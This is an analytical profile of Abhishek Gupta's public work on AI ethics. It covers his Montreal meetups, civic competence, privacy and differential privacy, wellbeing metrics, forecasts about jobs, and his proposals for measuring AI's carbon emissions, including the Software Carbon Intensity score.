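# Abhishek Gupta's talks, interviews and press commentary on AI ethics and governance, 2017 to 2024

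## Who Gupta was, and his early case for public understanding of AI (2017–2019)

Abhishek Gupta (20 December 1992 – 30 September 2024) was an Indian-born engineer who became known in Montreal as a speaker and writer on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The field covers the harms automated systems can do, who should be held responsible for them, and how companies and governments might prevent them. Gupta founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research and education body, and ran it while holding jobs in industry.

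According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024), Gupta earned a computer science degree at McGill University in 2015, worked as a software engineer at Ericsson, and launched the institute in May 2018. His author profile at The Conversation says he began researching ethics at McGill in 2017 and became a machine learning engineer at Microsoft in 2018. At Microsoft he also sat on a board for responsible AI, meaning the policies, tools and roles by which an organisation tries to keep its AI systems ethical, safe and lawful. He later joined Boston Consulting Group. According to BCG, he advised clients there with the firm's chief AI ethics officer. Asked in Tech Brew's *Coworking* (2023) to describe his job to an outsider, he answered, "Taming machines and the humans building those machines". He died in his sleep in India, aged 31.

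The record of Gupta's public appearances is incomplete. His own list of videos runs from September 2017 to November 2021, and his separate list of talks stops in April 2022. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Press* list continues to December 2024, with some sixty items, but it covers the institute as well as its founder. For many talks, these lists give only a title and a line or two of description. His November 2018 interview with Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, is typical. The summary from RBC Borealis omits his answers but lists the themes: job losses from automation, whether bias is the biggest problem in responsible AI, reasonable trade-offs for fairness, and "mathwashing", the habit of treating a result as objective because an algorithm produced it.

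### From a startup to the United Nations

Gupta was building a company that used machine learning to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment when he was invited to the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference in Geneva, according to *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile in McGill's alumni magazine (Akif, 2019). He organised a Montreal delegation to the June 2017 summit and led Canada's delegation the next year. The discussions in Geneva persuaded him that one startup could have only a small effect, while the ethics of AI was becoming a larger crisis that he could help to address.

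Gupta gave more than one account of what Canada lacked. In *The Ethics of AI in Medtech* (Abitbol, 2020), an interview with the head of a medical technology company, he recalled that Europe was far ahead in 2017 and that Canada had "relatively no discussions on this subject". He told Akif that interest in AI ethics existed "but it was mostly talk and very little action", and that this observation led to the institute. The dates may reconcile the two accounts, since the first describes Canada in mid-2017 and the second explains an organisation he launched a year later, when Montreal had plenty of talk. Even so, the first looks overstated, because his own entry for the 2017 summit describes a discussion of AI ethics work then under way in Montreal. The complaint that there was too much talk and too little action became a main theme of his later speeches.

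According to Akif, Gupta also worried that the most important debates were happening behind closed doors, and that public events on AI were mostly lectures where ordinary citizens could only listen. This worry explains the form his early work took.

In February 2018, Gupta and Fenwick McKelvey, who works on technology policy at Concordia University, published *How Canada can be a global leader in ethical AI*, which compared Canada's spending on AI research with its spending on governing the results (McKelvey and Gupta, 2018). The 2017 federal budget had put $125 million into a national AI strategy, and a Quebec project on AI and supply chains had just won a share of a $950 million fund. Ethics and governance received far less, and scattered local initiatives tried to fill the gap. McKelvey and Gupta argued that the money would widen the distance between technology firms and the public interest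 unless the government brought in people who study the social and political effects of technology.

They proposed mostly institutional remedies: guidance for researchers on how Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms applies to AI, a coordinated national effort that gave priority to marginalised voices, and long-term commitments from charitable funders. They also praised an open online consultation on the government's use of AI, to which they had contributed.

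### How the meetups worked

Gupta had been running a local version of such a consultation, the Montreal AI Ethics Meetups, since 2017. These were free evening discussions, held roughly every two weeks in borrowed rooms at companies and universities. Gupta (2019) explains the method and his reasons for it in *AI Ethics*, an account of a meetup on smart cities.

Gupta asked participants to read up before they arrived so that the group could skip the basics. For the smart cities session he set five compulsory articles and two optional "adventurous" ones, and he reported that "quite a few people manage to complete them". After a short introduction, he split the room into groups of three or four, because he believed that people stay quiet in large groups and feel obliged to contribute in small ones. The groups had two guiding questions to keep them on topic. One that evening was what three concrete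 steps citizens could take to better engage city officials. Each group then presented its conclusions and took questions from the rest.

Gupta advertised the events on Meetup, where the *AI Ethics* notice for one working session gives the timetable: five minutes of introduction from 6:30, fifty minutes in groups, thirty minutes of presentations and comments, and five minutes to close. McGill University's *Discussion with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute* (2019) still advertised much the same sequence that November, with readings sent out a week ahead.

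At the smart cities evening, for example, groups proposed seminars in public libraries, AI ethics in the high-school curriculum, and citizen panels chosen the way courts choose juries. One group argued that officials needed more room to make mistakes, because fear of public failure kept them on older technology. Another asked how any of this would work in a city without Montreal's supply of AI experts, a question Gupta recorded but did not answer.

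Akif put attendance at more than 1,400 by March 2019 and described a crowd in which an older high-school teacher and a university student might debate self-driving cars with AI specialists finishing their doctorates.

The figure may reflect sign-ups more than attendance. Gupta counted "1000+ people from the Montreal community as its members", and joining an online group takes less effort than reading five articles and attending an evening meeting.

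### The Montreal Declaration and the route to governments

The group's first large task was the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles that the Université de Montréal released for public comment in November 2017. The draft had seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who helped direct the project, told Akif that Gupta "organized seven meetings in no time" to review each principle.

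The event notices suggest five evenings, so Dilhac's seven probably fits the number of values better than the number of meetings. The third session covered both knowledge and democracy, while Meetup's *AI Ethics* notice for the "FINAL" working session listed only responsibility. Another Meetup notice announced an evening to combine the work of the "previous 4 sessions". There the group planned to go through the whole text and agree on a single submission, with a separate document if members wanted significant changes.

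It is hard to tell how much the submission influenced the Montreal Declaration. The published version, which is not binding, has ten principles. Solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability were added, while justice and knowledge no longer have separate headings. But Gupta's group was one of many contributors. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, on openparliament.ca, Dilhac described an online consultation and more than 20 public events over eight months, which over 500 people attended in person. Dilhac told Akif that the institute's report had "no doubt contributed" to the Declaration's success, but this is generous praise from a supporter and does not identify any clause that the group changed.

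Gupta told Akif that he had also passed on the meetups' ideas to Canadian government representatives at a G7 conference on AI in December 2018. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute answered official consultations in writing as well. Its *Response to the AHRC and WEF regarding Responsible Innovation in AI* (2019) was addressed to the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum. For a later submission to the European Commission (Gupta and Lanteigne, 2020), institute staff analysed the Commission's policy documents and supplemented their analysis with contributions from two public workshops. Citizens' views therefore reached governments through the institute's staff, who decided what to pass on.

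### Competent citizens as a defence against propaganda

By 2019 Gupta had linked public understanding of AI to the danger of automated political propaganda. He told Akif that the best defence against malicious uses of AI in politics was "building more competent citizens". He reasoned that people who ask how credible a source is, and who understand the technology, will know what to look for and can then fight such misuse.

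Meetup's *AI Ethics* notice for an evening on algorithms in politics shows how he taught the subject. The required reading included a study of bots, or automated accounts, in the 2016 US election. Groups had twenty minutes to confer. Most of the evening was for three-minute presentations, each followed by four minutes of questions from the other groups. Participants were to write a short article from the results.

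The first step of the argument is plausible for some kinds of propaganda. A reader can check who published an article, but will find it much harder to notice that a network of bots has made the article look popular, or that a campaign has used personal data to decide who sees it. Literacy may tell people that these techniques exist without helping them to spot them. The word "best" also implies a comparison, but in the interview Gupta did not weigh education against other defences, such as rules for platforms or limits on targeted political advertising.

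Gupta did not cite trial evidence for the claim either, and the meetups could not provide it, because participants had chosen to come and many were probably more sceptical than average beforehand. A fair test would randomly assign people to a course or to no course, show both groups a mix of honest and manipulative material, and test them again some weeks later. Without the honest material, a course that taught people to distrust everything would look like a success. Gupta's reports describe lively discussion and good ideas, which is evidence that the format got people talking, but they do not show whether anyone became harder to fool.

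### Civic competence

Gupta later named the idea "civic competence" and gave it a wider purpose. In March 2021 he posted a TEDx talk called "Civic competence against the invisible hand of AI". In a one-sentence summary, he describes civic competence as a way to make ordinary people aware of the harms AI systems can cause and equip them to challenge those systems. The summary does not include the talk's reasoning, but he had published an argument under the same name two months earlier.

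In *Why civic competence in AI ethics is needed in 2021*, Gupta (2021) gave a working definition of civic competence as the ability of people from all walks of life to take a meaningful part in discussions of a subject. For him, meaningful participation required people to understand the basic issues, know what others had already tried, and look for realistic solutions.

He gave three reasons for wanting it. First, governments, universities, companies and campaign groups all have agendas and funding sources that give them blind spots, and a competent public can act as a counterweight. Second, a crowd brings in experience that no panel of experts could list in advance. Gupta conceded that open invitations attract poor suggestions and trolling, but said, without giving examples, that the institute's workshops had produced brilliant ideas that experts had missed. Third, people who recognise common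 patterns of harm can serve as a "crowdsourced watchdog", alerting journalists and researchers to problems.

The watchdog idea is the main advance on the 2019 claim, which depended on each citizen resisting manipulation alone. It requires only that some people notice a fault and somebody listens, which is less demanding and probably more realistic. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has kept the idea since his death, and its *About* page still calls civic competence "the foundation of change".

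One objection is that this asks the wrong people to do the work. Citizens did not build the systems, cannot inspect them and are mostly busy with other things. Gupta's op-ed asked them to study the nuances, give money or time to local groups, and keep taking part when the debate seemed stuck, which he admitted might be "the hardest ask". The people with the least spare time may also be those most hurt by faulty systems.

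His partial reply was that companies have duties too. *Abhishek Gupta on AI Ethics at the HBS Tech Conference* (Wright, 2021), a colleague's summary of a keynote from the month the TEDx talk was posted, reports that he wanted developers to involve affected communities early in design rather than rely on second-hand accounts of their views. He also called for chief ethics officers with the power to change things. In 2018, he and McKelvey had already asked for strong government guidelines. His position was never that literacy alone would be enough, so the objection applies more to the 2019 slogan than to the rest of his case.

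It still has some force. In Wright's summary, Gupta worried that without policy, companies would keep gaining dominance and no social movement could adequately stop them. If so, a well-informed public can find and publicise the harm but still depends on a regulator or a company to fix it.

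## From principles to working practice (2020–2021)

Gupta had complained that Canada talked a lot about AI ethics but did little about it, and in 2020 he extended that complaint to the whole field. He made it most fully on *Center Stage*, a podcast from the Project Management Institute, a professional association. The host, Joe Cahill, interviewed him about the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), in which Gupta's team summarised recent research and journalism.

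Cahill asked how executives in business and government were handling problems too big for any one person. Gupta replied that the conversation was still stuck on theory, posturing and "figuring out the taxonomy or the semantics" of the ideas. He partly blamed specialisation, saying that researchers in privacy, disinformation or machine learning security had so much to read in their own area that they missed solutions others had already tried.

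The institute's report was more positive about the many ethics guidelines from governments, companies and campaign groups. It described them as "a healthy ecosystem", but acknowledged that their number could overwhelm anyone looking for the right set. These judgements are compatible, because a variety of principles is useful while people are still working out what matters, but less useful to an engineer who has to choose one set and apply it.

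### Small steps inside existing work

Gupta's remedy was to operationalise ethical principles, which means turning them into routine steps in designing, building and running AI systems. He advised project managers to introduce these steps in "small, digestible chunks", at points in a product's development where they would not disrupt how people already worked.

Ordinary employees had told Gupta they wanted to apply guidelines with as little friction as possible, while middle and senior managers wanted to know whether the measures worked. For Gupta, that meant checking each measure against the goal the organisation had set for it, rather than against profit. He also wanted employees to keep control, and said many ethical proposals were "absolute solutions" that took decisions away from the people who knew the work best.

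Some evidence supports the part about friction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised a study in which Microsoft researchers interviewed practitioners from a dozen technology companies about ethics checklists. Engineers seldom raised concerns and could suffer socially for doing so. According to the summary, checklists would need to fit existing workflows for people to use them. This is evidence about what staff will adopt, though, and the product may stay the same even if everyone fills in the checklist.

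Some safeguards also work by causing friction. A review that can never delay a release will be popular with the release team, even if it is ineffective. Checking results, as Gupta insisted on doing, would expose such a review, but this would help only if managers were then willing to add a more disruptive one.

Leaving control with employees has a similar limit. Another summary in the institute's report described staff who pushed for ethical design in their own time, sometimes at the risk of their jobs, and argued that only policy from the top could make such efforts last. Gupta seems to have accepted this. According to Wright, he said in his March 2021 keynote at Harvard Business School that harms from AI were often two steps away from decision-makers, who therefore gave them less weight. He wanted executives to provide the authority and employees the judgement, which is sensible but does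 not settle what happens when they disagree.

### Safeguards in a medical product

Gupta had given more concrete advice in June 2020, in his discussion with Jeremie Abitbol, whose company was planning AI tools to support doctors during procedures such as endoscopy. He told Abitbol to build ethics in from the start, "baking it in rather than bolting it on later". He compared this to the cybersecurity principle that the cost of adding protection rises tenfold at each later stage of development. He offered no evidence for the figure, which is best read as a rule of thumb. Later fixes plausibly do cost more, since a team that discovers a gap in its data late may have to collect more data and retrain the model.

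Missing data was one of Gupta's examples. If some patients have not given their age, a developer can guess the missing values or delete the incomplete records, and either choice changes the data. If a minority group makes up 50 of 1,000 patients, and half of its members withhold their age while everyone else answers, deletion cuts the group from 5% of the data to about 2.6%. With less data on those patients, the model may serve them badly. Gupta did not say which option was better, but he wanted developers to document the choice and understand its effect.

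Gupta was also concerned about patients unlike anyone in the training data. A model can guess or decline to answer in such cases, and he thought guardrails were almost always better than a guess, especially in medicine. For deliberate attacks, such as changing a few pixels so that a model mistakes a cat for guacamole, he recommended testing models on known malicious examples. A model can pass such a test and still fail against a new attack, which supports his further advice to use "defence in depth". This means combining several protections, including filters on what the system learns from, just as a bank does not rely on a single guard to protect its cash.

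Gupta did not think that having a doctor approve every result was enough of a safeguard. He feared an "atrophy of skills", in which clinicians come to depend on advice that is usually right and stop questioning it, as drivers do with satellite navigation. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he had made a related point in *Fortune* about the "token human", arguing that people working with AI need to understand that its outputs are probabilistic, even when it has been right in 99% of cases.

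This worry complicates his other advice. When a system declines to answer in an unusual case, a doctor has to handle it. If the doctor is out of practice on ordinary cases, the guardrail protects the patient less than it appears to. Similarly, leaving employees in control of ethical measures does little good if they lack the skill to exercise that control.

### Why removing names does not make data anonymous

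Privacy was the most detailed example in the podcast. Cahill asked what Gupta would suggest to "citizen developers", people who build apps with tools that need little or no programming. Gupta advised looking first at existing open-source tools for protecting privacy or reducing bias, and being wary of the most popular approach. He said researchers had known for decades that anonymising data is not enough to protect it, although many people believe it is, and cited Netflix as an example.

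In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers to contestants. The company said it had removed all information identifying customers, leaving only ratings and dates.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed how little this achieved. Suppose an attacker knows a few films a colleague has seen, roughly what the colleague thought of them and roughly when. A program scores every record by how well it matches this information. Films with fewer ratings count for more, because each film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A match on a film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as a match on a film with 100,000.

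The program accepts the top record only if its score beats the runner-up's by a margin that Narayanan and Shmatikov set at 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it reports no match. The check matters because Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the colleague might not be among them.

Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. In the remaining cases, the attacker lacked about three bits of information, roughly equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely records.

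Narayanan and Shmatikov put names to Netflix records by matching them to known users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people rate films publicly. The matches exposed the users' other ratings and, through those, their apparent political preferences. Gupta's account was accurate in outline, but he made the method sound more selective than it was by saying that the researchers had picked obscure films with few ratings. Their program also used common films but gave them less weight.

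Gupta's second case was Strava, a fitness app. He said that its release of exercise data had unintentionally revealed the locations of some US military bases, because soldiers exercise in such regimented ways. The combined pattern of many people's exercise was enough to reveal the bases without identifying any individual soldier.

### How differential privacy works

Gupta recommended differential privacy, a method that adds a measured amount of random noise to results computed from a dataset. His reasons, he told Project Management Institute listeners, were that it offers some guarantee of privacy even if other organisations later release related data, and that it has an adjustable setting that trades privacy against usefulness.

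The setting is a number, usually written ε (epsilon). Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes Joe's record and the other does not. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including Joe's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. When ε is close to zero, this factor is close to one, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the published result about whether Joe was in the data.

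Suppose an employer wants to publish how many staff have reported back pain, and the true number is 40. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the employer can meet the definition by adding a random number, with an average size of 1/ε, from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve centred on zero). The last column below shows how much the published count could change the belief of someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Joe was in the count.

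| ε | Largest change in likelihood (e^ε) | Average error in the count | Most that a 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 100 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 1 | 73.1% |

At ε = 0.01, Joe is very safe but the count is useless. Raising ε to 1 makes the count good, but a suspicious manager could then learn a fair amount about Joe. Repeated releases also add up, so ten counts at ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 1.

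Gupta's first reason is correct, but the guarantee covers only the result already released. No later dataset can weaken that guarantee, because it holds whatever else an attacker knows. But if another company publishes Joe's raw details, differential privacy at the first company does not protect them.

Strava is a poor example to use in support of differential privacy. The method hides the contribution of one person, but a base where hundreds of soldiers run the same circuit could still show up clearly after the noise is added. Preventing that disclosure would have required someone to consider what the combined data might reveal, and perhaps to leave some places out.

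Citizen developers would also face practical difficulties. An average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 100,000 but is serious in a count of 40, so the method suits large datasets better than the small ones a single office is likely to have. Someone must still choose ε by judging how much risk to Joe is acceptable, which the software cannot do. The tools also need upkeep. According to Wright's summary of the Harvard keynote, Gupta noted that much open-source software depends on a few volunteers, who tend to burn out, and that money from large companies could help them but might come with conflicting aims.

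Even so, his approach is at its best on privacy. He starts from a principle that everyone accepts, finds that the usual practice does not satisfy it, and offers an alternative with a number that a manager can check.

### Wellbeing as a number

Gupta was much less keen on numbers when Cahill asked about designing products to improve human wellbeing. He compared measuring wellbeing to photographing the orange sky over California during the recent wildfires, when phone cameras failed to capture the colours people could see. A company might try to infer happiness from the number and length of someone's messages, or from how many likes they receive. Gupta asked whether these figures could capture satisfaction at all, and whether companies should try to measure it.

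He objected that numbers leave out much of what matters in a life, and that a measure such as engagement also serves the company's interests. A platform can keep people watching one video after another, show them advertisements and describe the result as satisfaction. He mentioned "dark design patterns", features that keep people hooked for profit.

His healthcare example was a system that prompted doctors to discuss the end of life with patients who showed early signs of terminal decline. The prediction was uncertain, and hearing it would itself affect the patient's wellbeing. Such a conversation may cause distress that day and still let the patient choose how to spend the time left. A score based on mood would count only the distress. The example therefore supports Gupta's point about lost detail, but it does not show that the conversation was a mistake.

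The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's own report was more favourable to measurement. It criticised Facebook for not publishing an evaluation of its attempt to promote "meaningful" interactions, which used panels of users to decide what counted as meaningful. But the report argued that designers had to try something and improve it by regularly revising their measures in consultation with users.

Gupta's scepticism is also in tension with his request that managers measure whether ethical safeguards work. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish between using a measure to check results and using it as a target to optimise. A company can learn from a survey that a new feature has made people lonelier. If it then trains a system to raise the survey score, the system may do so without reducing loneliness. Gupta did not draw this distinction in the interview, but it would preserve most of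 his objection while still allowing managers to measure safeguards.

Gupta discussed social media again in an October 2020 episode of *Machine Learning Street Talk* on *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media platforms. His list of videos describes the episode only as a discussion with the four hosts about several topics from the film and AI ethics in general.

### "Stasis" in 2021

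Gupta still thought the field was stuck a year after the podcast, when he gave a 30-minute talk, "Stasis in AI Ethics", at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, on Sunday 8 August 2021. In his short description of the talk, he wrote that AI ethics had reached a stasis in applying its ideas to real situations, and he promised ways to address the problem without naming them. An entry titled *Stasis in AI Ethics* in a catalogue from We Count, a Canadian inclusive design project, attributes the stasis to a disconnect between theoretical advances and their implementation. This complaint that practice lagged behind theory differs slightly from the one in 2020 that the field was lost in definitions.

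"Stasis" was a strong word for that weekend, because the conference programme from AI Village (2021), the group that hosted the talk, also lists the results of an "ethics bug bounty" for Twitter. The bounty used the security industry's practice of rewarding outsiders who find faults. It was only one contest, but it was the kind of practical borrowing between fields that Gupta had been asking for.

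Others had noticed the same gap. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report, Volume 5* (2021), published the month before the talk, included an item called "Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI". By then Gupta was spending much of his time working on the problem. A May biography, CCA's *Abhishek Gupta* (2021), mentions his forthcoming book *Actionable AI Ethics*, a hands-on guide to putting AI ethics into practice. He had lectured on the subject to McGill computer science students that April, and he later took the same practical approach to measuring AI's carbon emissions.

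In a 2021 talk on "The Lab Notebook", Gupta described his frustration at returning to an old experiment and not remembering why he had chosen a model or changed the data. He also helped to organise a workshop on negative results and project post-mortems that April, according to his list of talks. Without good records, nobody can check a decision such as deleting the patients who withheld their age, though records alone do not make a system fair.

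### Jobs, and the next 35 or 40 years

Gupta thought that people were arguing about the wrong things on employment, too. According to The Tech Humanist Show's *Episode 15* (2020), he represented Canada as an expert on the future of work in a US State Department visitor programme. He told Cahill that his institute tried to give business leaders a more nuanced view of which parts of their employees' work created value and which parts near-term technology could automate.

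Gupta said that "fantastical claims" about AI might come true, but perhaps "35 or 40 years from now", and that policy made today should deal with AI's current effects. He was "not one to say" that people should ignore long-term concerns, and he hoped that present policy would be consistent with them. But he opposed looking only at a distant future that might never arrive.

Gupta predicted that self-driving vehicles could eventually save millions of lives, but that accidents might rise while human and automated drivers shared the road. Some truckers had already moved to driving freight trucks remotely, and he expected others to lose their jobs. He also thought software could transcribe doctors' notes and powered exoskeletons could protect factory workers from injury. He did not trust the market to produce good outcomes by itself. Workers would need to keep retraining, as seriously as if they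 were taking a degree, because whole fields might change or disappear every decade or so. He considered critical thinking and the ability to manage people "timeless and eternal" skills.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had been less definite about timing. It wrote in its report that estimates for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, ranged from the next decade to the second half of the century. It also welcomed an article proposing four warning signs of more general AI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, AI doctors, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Such conversation systems have been in everyday use for several years.

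Gupta did not say which claims he considered fantastical, so no one can check his forecast item by item. But 35 or 40 years from 2020 is 2055 to 2060, and at least one of the four warning signs arrived decades earlier.

Gupta told Cahill that the time it took for a laboratory result to become a mass product had fallen from between five and fifteen years to perhaps one. He used this to explain why people struggled to keep up, but did not apply it to his own timescale.

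The timescale matters most to his advice on planning. A list of tasks that near-term technology can automate helps an employer if it stays accurate for several years, but much less if it is out of date within months. His suggestion that journalists leave fact-gathering to AI and do the analysis themselves also assumed that machines would remain weak at analysis. "Eternal" was a risky word for either skill, though managing people may remain a human skill for longer than analysis.

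Gupta's advice on privacy and his case for layered defences were not tied to a particular time. His advice to leave control with the employees closest to the work is harder to assess, because it assumed that they would keep doing the work and know it in detail. If a model completes a whole task, the person who approves the result may never acquire that knowledge, and software engineers could lose their skills, as Gupta feared doctors would.

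## The environmental cost of AI (2020–2023)

In June 2020 Gupta proposed an environmental certificate for AI systems. Most research on AI and the environment at the time was on how AI could help against climate change. In *SECure*, Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley (2020) praised that work but looked at the emissions of AI itself. Green AI aims to reduce those emissions and the energy used to develop and run AI.

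Gupta proposed a single certificate to cover both environmental and social harms with Camylle Lanteigne, a colleague at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Sara Kingsley of Carnegie Mellon University. It had four parts: compute-efficient learning, federated learning, data sovereignty and a label for buyers.

Compute-efficient learning means getting a similar result from less calculation. For example, a developer can store a model's numbers with fewer digits, so that the model runs on cheaper chips with a small loss of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues also saw a social benefit, because a student with only a laptop could do serious research. They planned to turn such hardware and software choices into one standard number but were still looking for the right formula.

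Federated learning trains a shared model on many people's own devices, so the raw data never leaves them. It was included mainly for privacy. It might also cut carbon emissions if the devices ran on clean electricity, but the three acknowledged that a data centre with clean power could be more efficient and that this still needed testing.

Data sovereignty gives people control over how others use their data and for how long, including the right to withdraw consent. That right is hard to honour because, according to the proposal, removing one person's influence from a trained model usually means training it again. Retraining uses energy, so a company that honoured this part of the certificate might do worse on compute efficiency. The proposal included no method for weighing data sovereignty against compute efficiency in a single certificate.

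The label was inspired by LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, and its design is the strongest part of the proposal. Companies usually display a certification mark without the document that lists which parts of the system the certifier examined, so a firm could submit one minor component and put the mark on the whole product. Gupta and colleagues wanted the certificate itself to state its scope. They also wanted it to expire quickly, because AI systems change, and to rely on automated checks so that small firms could afford it.

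They expected the label to work as fair-trade labels do, partly because people like to be seen making virtuous choices. This seems more likely for electric cars, one of their examples, than for software, because neighbours can see a car but not which model sorts someone's email. The person reading the email often did not choose the model either. Governments and large business customers would be better targets for the label.

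VentureBeat (2020) covered the proposal that month, noting rival schemes such as IBM's voluntary factsheets, and concluded, "The trick is adoption, of course". Adoption has been the problem, and the project page for *SECure* still describes the work as "currently in its infancy". The OECD lists the certificate in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the listing does not show that anyone has used it to certify a system.

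### Carbon, money and access

Gupta made the wider argument in *The Imperative for Sustainable AI Systems*, a 2021 essay in The Gradient that won the magazine's first essay prize. He used "sustainable" to cover social justice as well as the environment because he thought building ever larger models damaged both.

Only rich organisations can afford to train the largest models. Their products then attract more users, who supply more data, which helps improve the next model. Gupta saw a similar cycle in research, where well-funded labs can run more experiments, publish more and use the publications to raise more money. Renting computers can also be too expensive for people outside North America and Europe. He doubted that AI could do good in places where people could not build their own systems.

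He also argued that the last small gains in accuracy can add a lot of carbon emissions. Half the carbon released in training one speech-recognition system came from lowering its word error rate, or how often it gets a word wrong, by a final 0.3. He recommended using smaller models, making better use of existing hardware, and running jobs where and when electricity is clean. He cited a thirtyfold difference in carbon per unit of electricity between the dirtiest regions of the United States and the cleanest in Canada.

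Carbon emissions and concentrated power both grow with computation, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the other, which weakens the argument. A large company could cut its emissions by up to 97% by moving its training to a clean Canadian grid and still keep all its power over the market. Smaller models help a poorly funded student, but the large company can use the same techniques to get more out of its own budget.

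Gupta made a narrower argument in *Towards Sustainable AI*, an interview with The Science of Where Magazine, than in the earlier essay. He said AI risked "eating the planet" because it was spreading into every part of life and reshaping the world to collect and move more data, and he did not mention concentrated power. This is a concern about the total amount of AI, which does not necessarily fall when each system becomes more efficient.

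### How the carbon score works

By the time he wrote the essay, Gupta had a better prospect than SECure for a standard measure. He wrote that there was still "no certificate or standardized way" to report the environmental impact of software, and pointed readers to the Green Software Foundation, an industry body. He chaired its standards working group, which was developing the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), a carbon score per unit of use. The formula is

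SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* defines the terms as follows. The last column gives invented figures for a small online service.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Electricity used by the hardware, including machines reserved but idle | 100 kWh |
| I | Greenhouse gases released per unit of electricity in that region | 400 g/kWh |
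| M | The software's share of embodied emissions, from making and disposing of the hardware | 5,000 g |
| R | The functional unit, chosen to fit how use of the software grows | One request, of which there were 10,000 |

Electricity accounts for 100 × 400 = 40,000 g. Adding 5,000 g for the hardware brings the total to 45,000 g, and dividing by 10,000 requests gives a score of 4.5 g per request.

M takes the most work to calculate. The developer multiplies the device's total embodied emissions by the share of its life and the share of its capacity that the software reserves. A device with 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a four-year life accounts for about 28 g an hour, so a program that reserves a quarter of its capacity for an hour accounts for about 7 g. The 5,000 g in the example equals reserving the whole device for a little over a week.

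If the service halves its electricity use, the score falls to 2.5 g. If it instead moves to a grid that emits 40 g/kWh, the score falls to 0.9 g, more than half of which comes from the hardware. Buying carbon offsets does not lower the score, because the Green Software Foundation excludes them, along with renewable energy credits and power purchase agreements.

### The 2022 podcast: accounting, boundaries and shared costs

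In June 2022, Gupta discussed the subject in *How does AI and ML Impact Climate Change?*, an episode of the foundation's podcast, Environment Variables. Chris Adams hosted, and the other guests were Will Buchanan of Microsoft's Azure ML and Lynn Kaack, an assistant professor at the Hertie School in Berlin.

Gupta argued that carbon accounting must change behaviour. The SCI suits this aim better than an annual company total, which an engineer can do little with. An engineer who sees a score of 4.5 g per request can shrink the model, move the job or reserve fewer machines, and then check whether the score fell. This works only if someone cares about the result.

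The guests also discussed where to draw a system's boundary. The SCI requires a team to count all infrastructure that contributes "significantly" to running the software, but sets no numerical threshold. Its list of items a team may need to count includes storage, networks, testing, backups and model training. Two teams could therefore apply the SCI in good faith and get very different scores for the same product.

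Training matters most here. A model is trained on data once, while inference is each later use of the finished model, so a fair score per request has to divide the training emissions among all those uses. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimated in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models, released about 4,251 tonnes of greenhouse gases. Divided among a billion requests, that is 4.25 g each, which would nearly double the example service's score, but among 100 billion it is about 0.04 g each, which would hardly change it.

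A developer has to guess the number of uses in advance, and an optimistic guess makes the training emissions per use look close to zero. A popular model will also look greener than an unpopular one even if training both released the same amount of carbon.

Kaack raised the more basic problem that greater efficiency can increase total use, which economists call the Jevons paradox. If the example service cut its score from 4.5 g to 2.5 g and the lower running cost tripled its requests, the score would improve by 44%, but emissions would rise from 45 kg to 75 kg.

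The SCI cannot detect this because it is a rate. Most of the remedies in Gupta's essay cannot prevent it either, since companies can put small, cheap models everywhere. A company that wants to know whether its emissions are falling needs to publish its total emissions as well as its SCI score.

### Failed runs and models nobody uses

The guests also talked about failed training runs, which developers seldom report. Later evidence strongly supports this complaint. Morrison and colleagues, who had access to the full records for Olmo 3, found that development took 82.2% of the computing time (6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU hours). Reporting only the final runs would understate the impact by a factor of about five.

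Development took 68.5% of the computing time for pretraining, where the final run is very large, but 97.5% for the next stage, where the team tried many mixtures of data. An earlier paper from the same project, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), had put the impact of development at only about half that of training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

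Commercial companies seem to follow the same pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These figures measure money, not electricity. The rest of the spending includes basic research and the creation of artificial training data, and because much of that work was useful, it is more accurate to call it unreported than failed.

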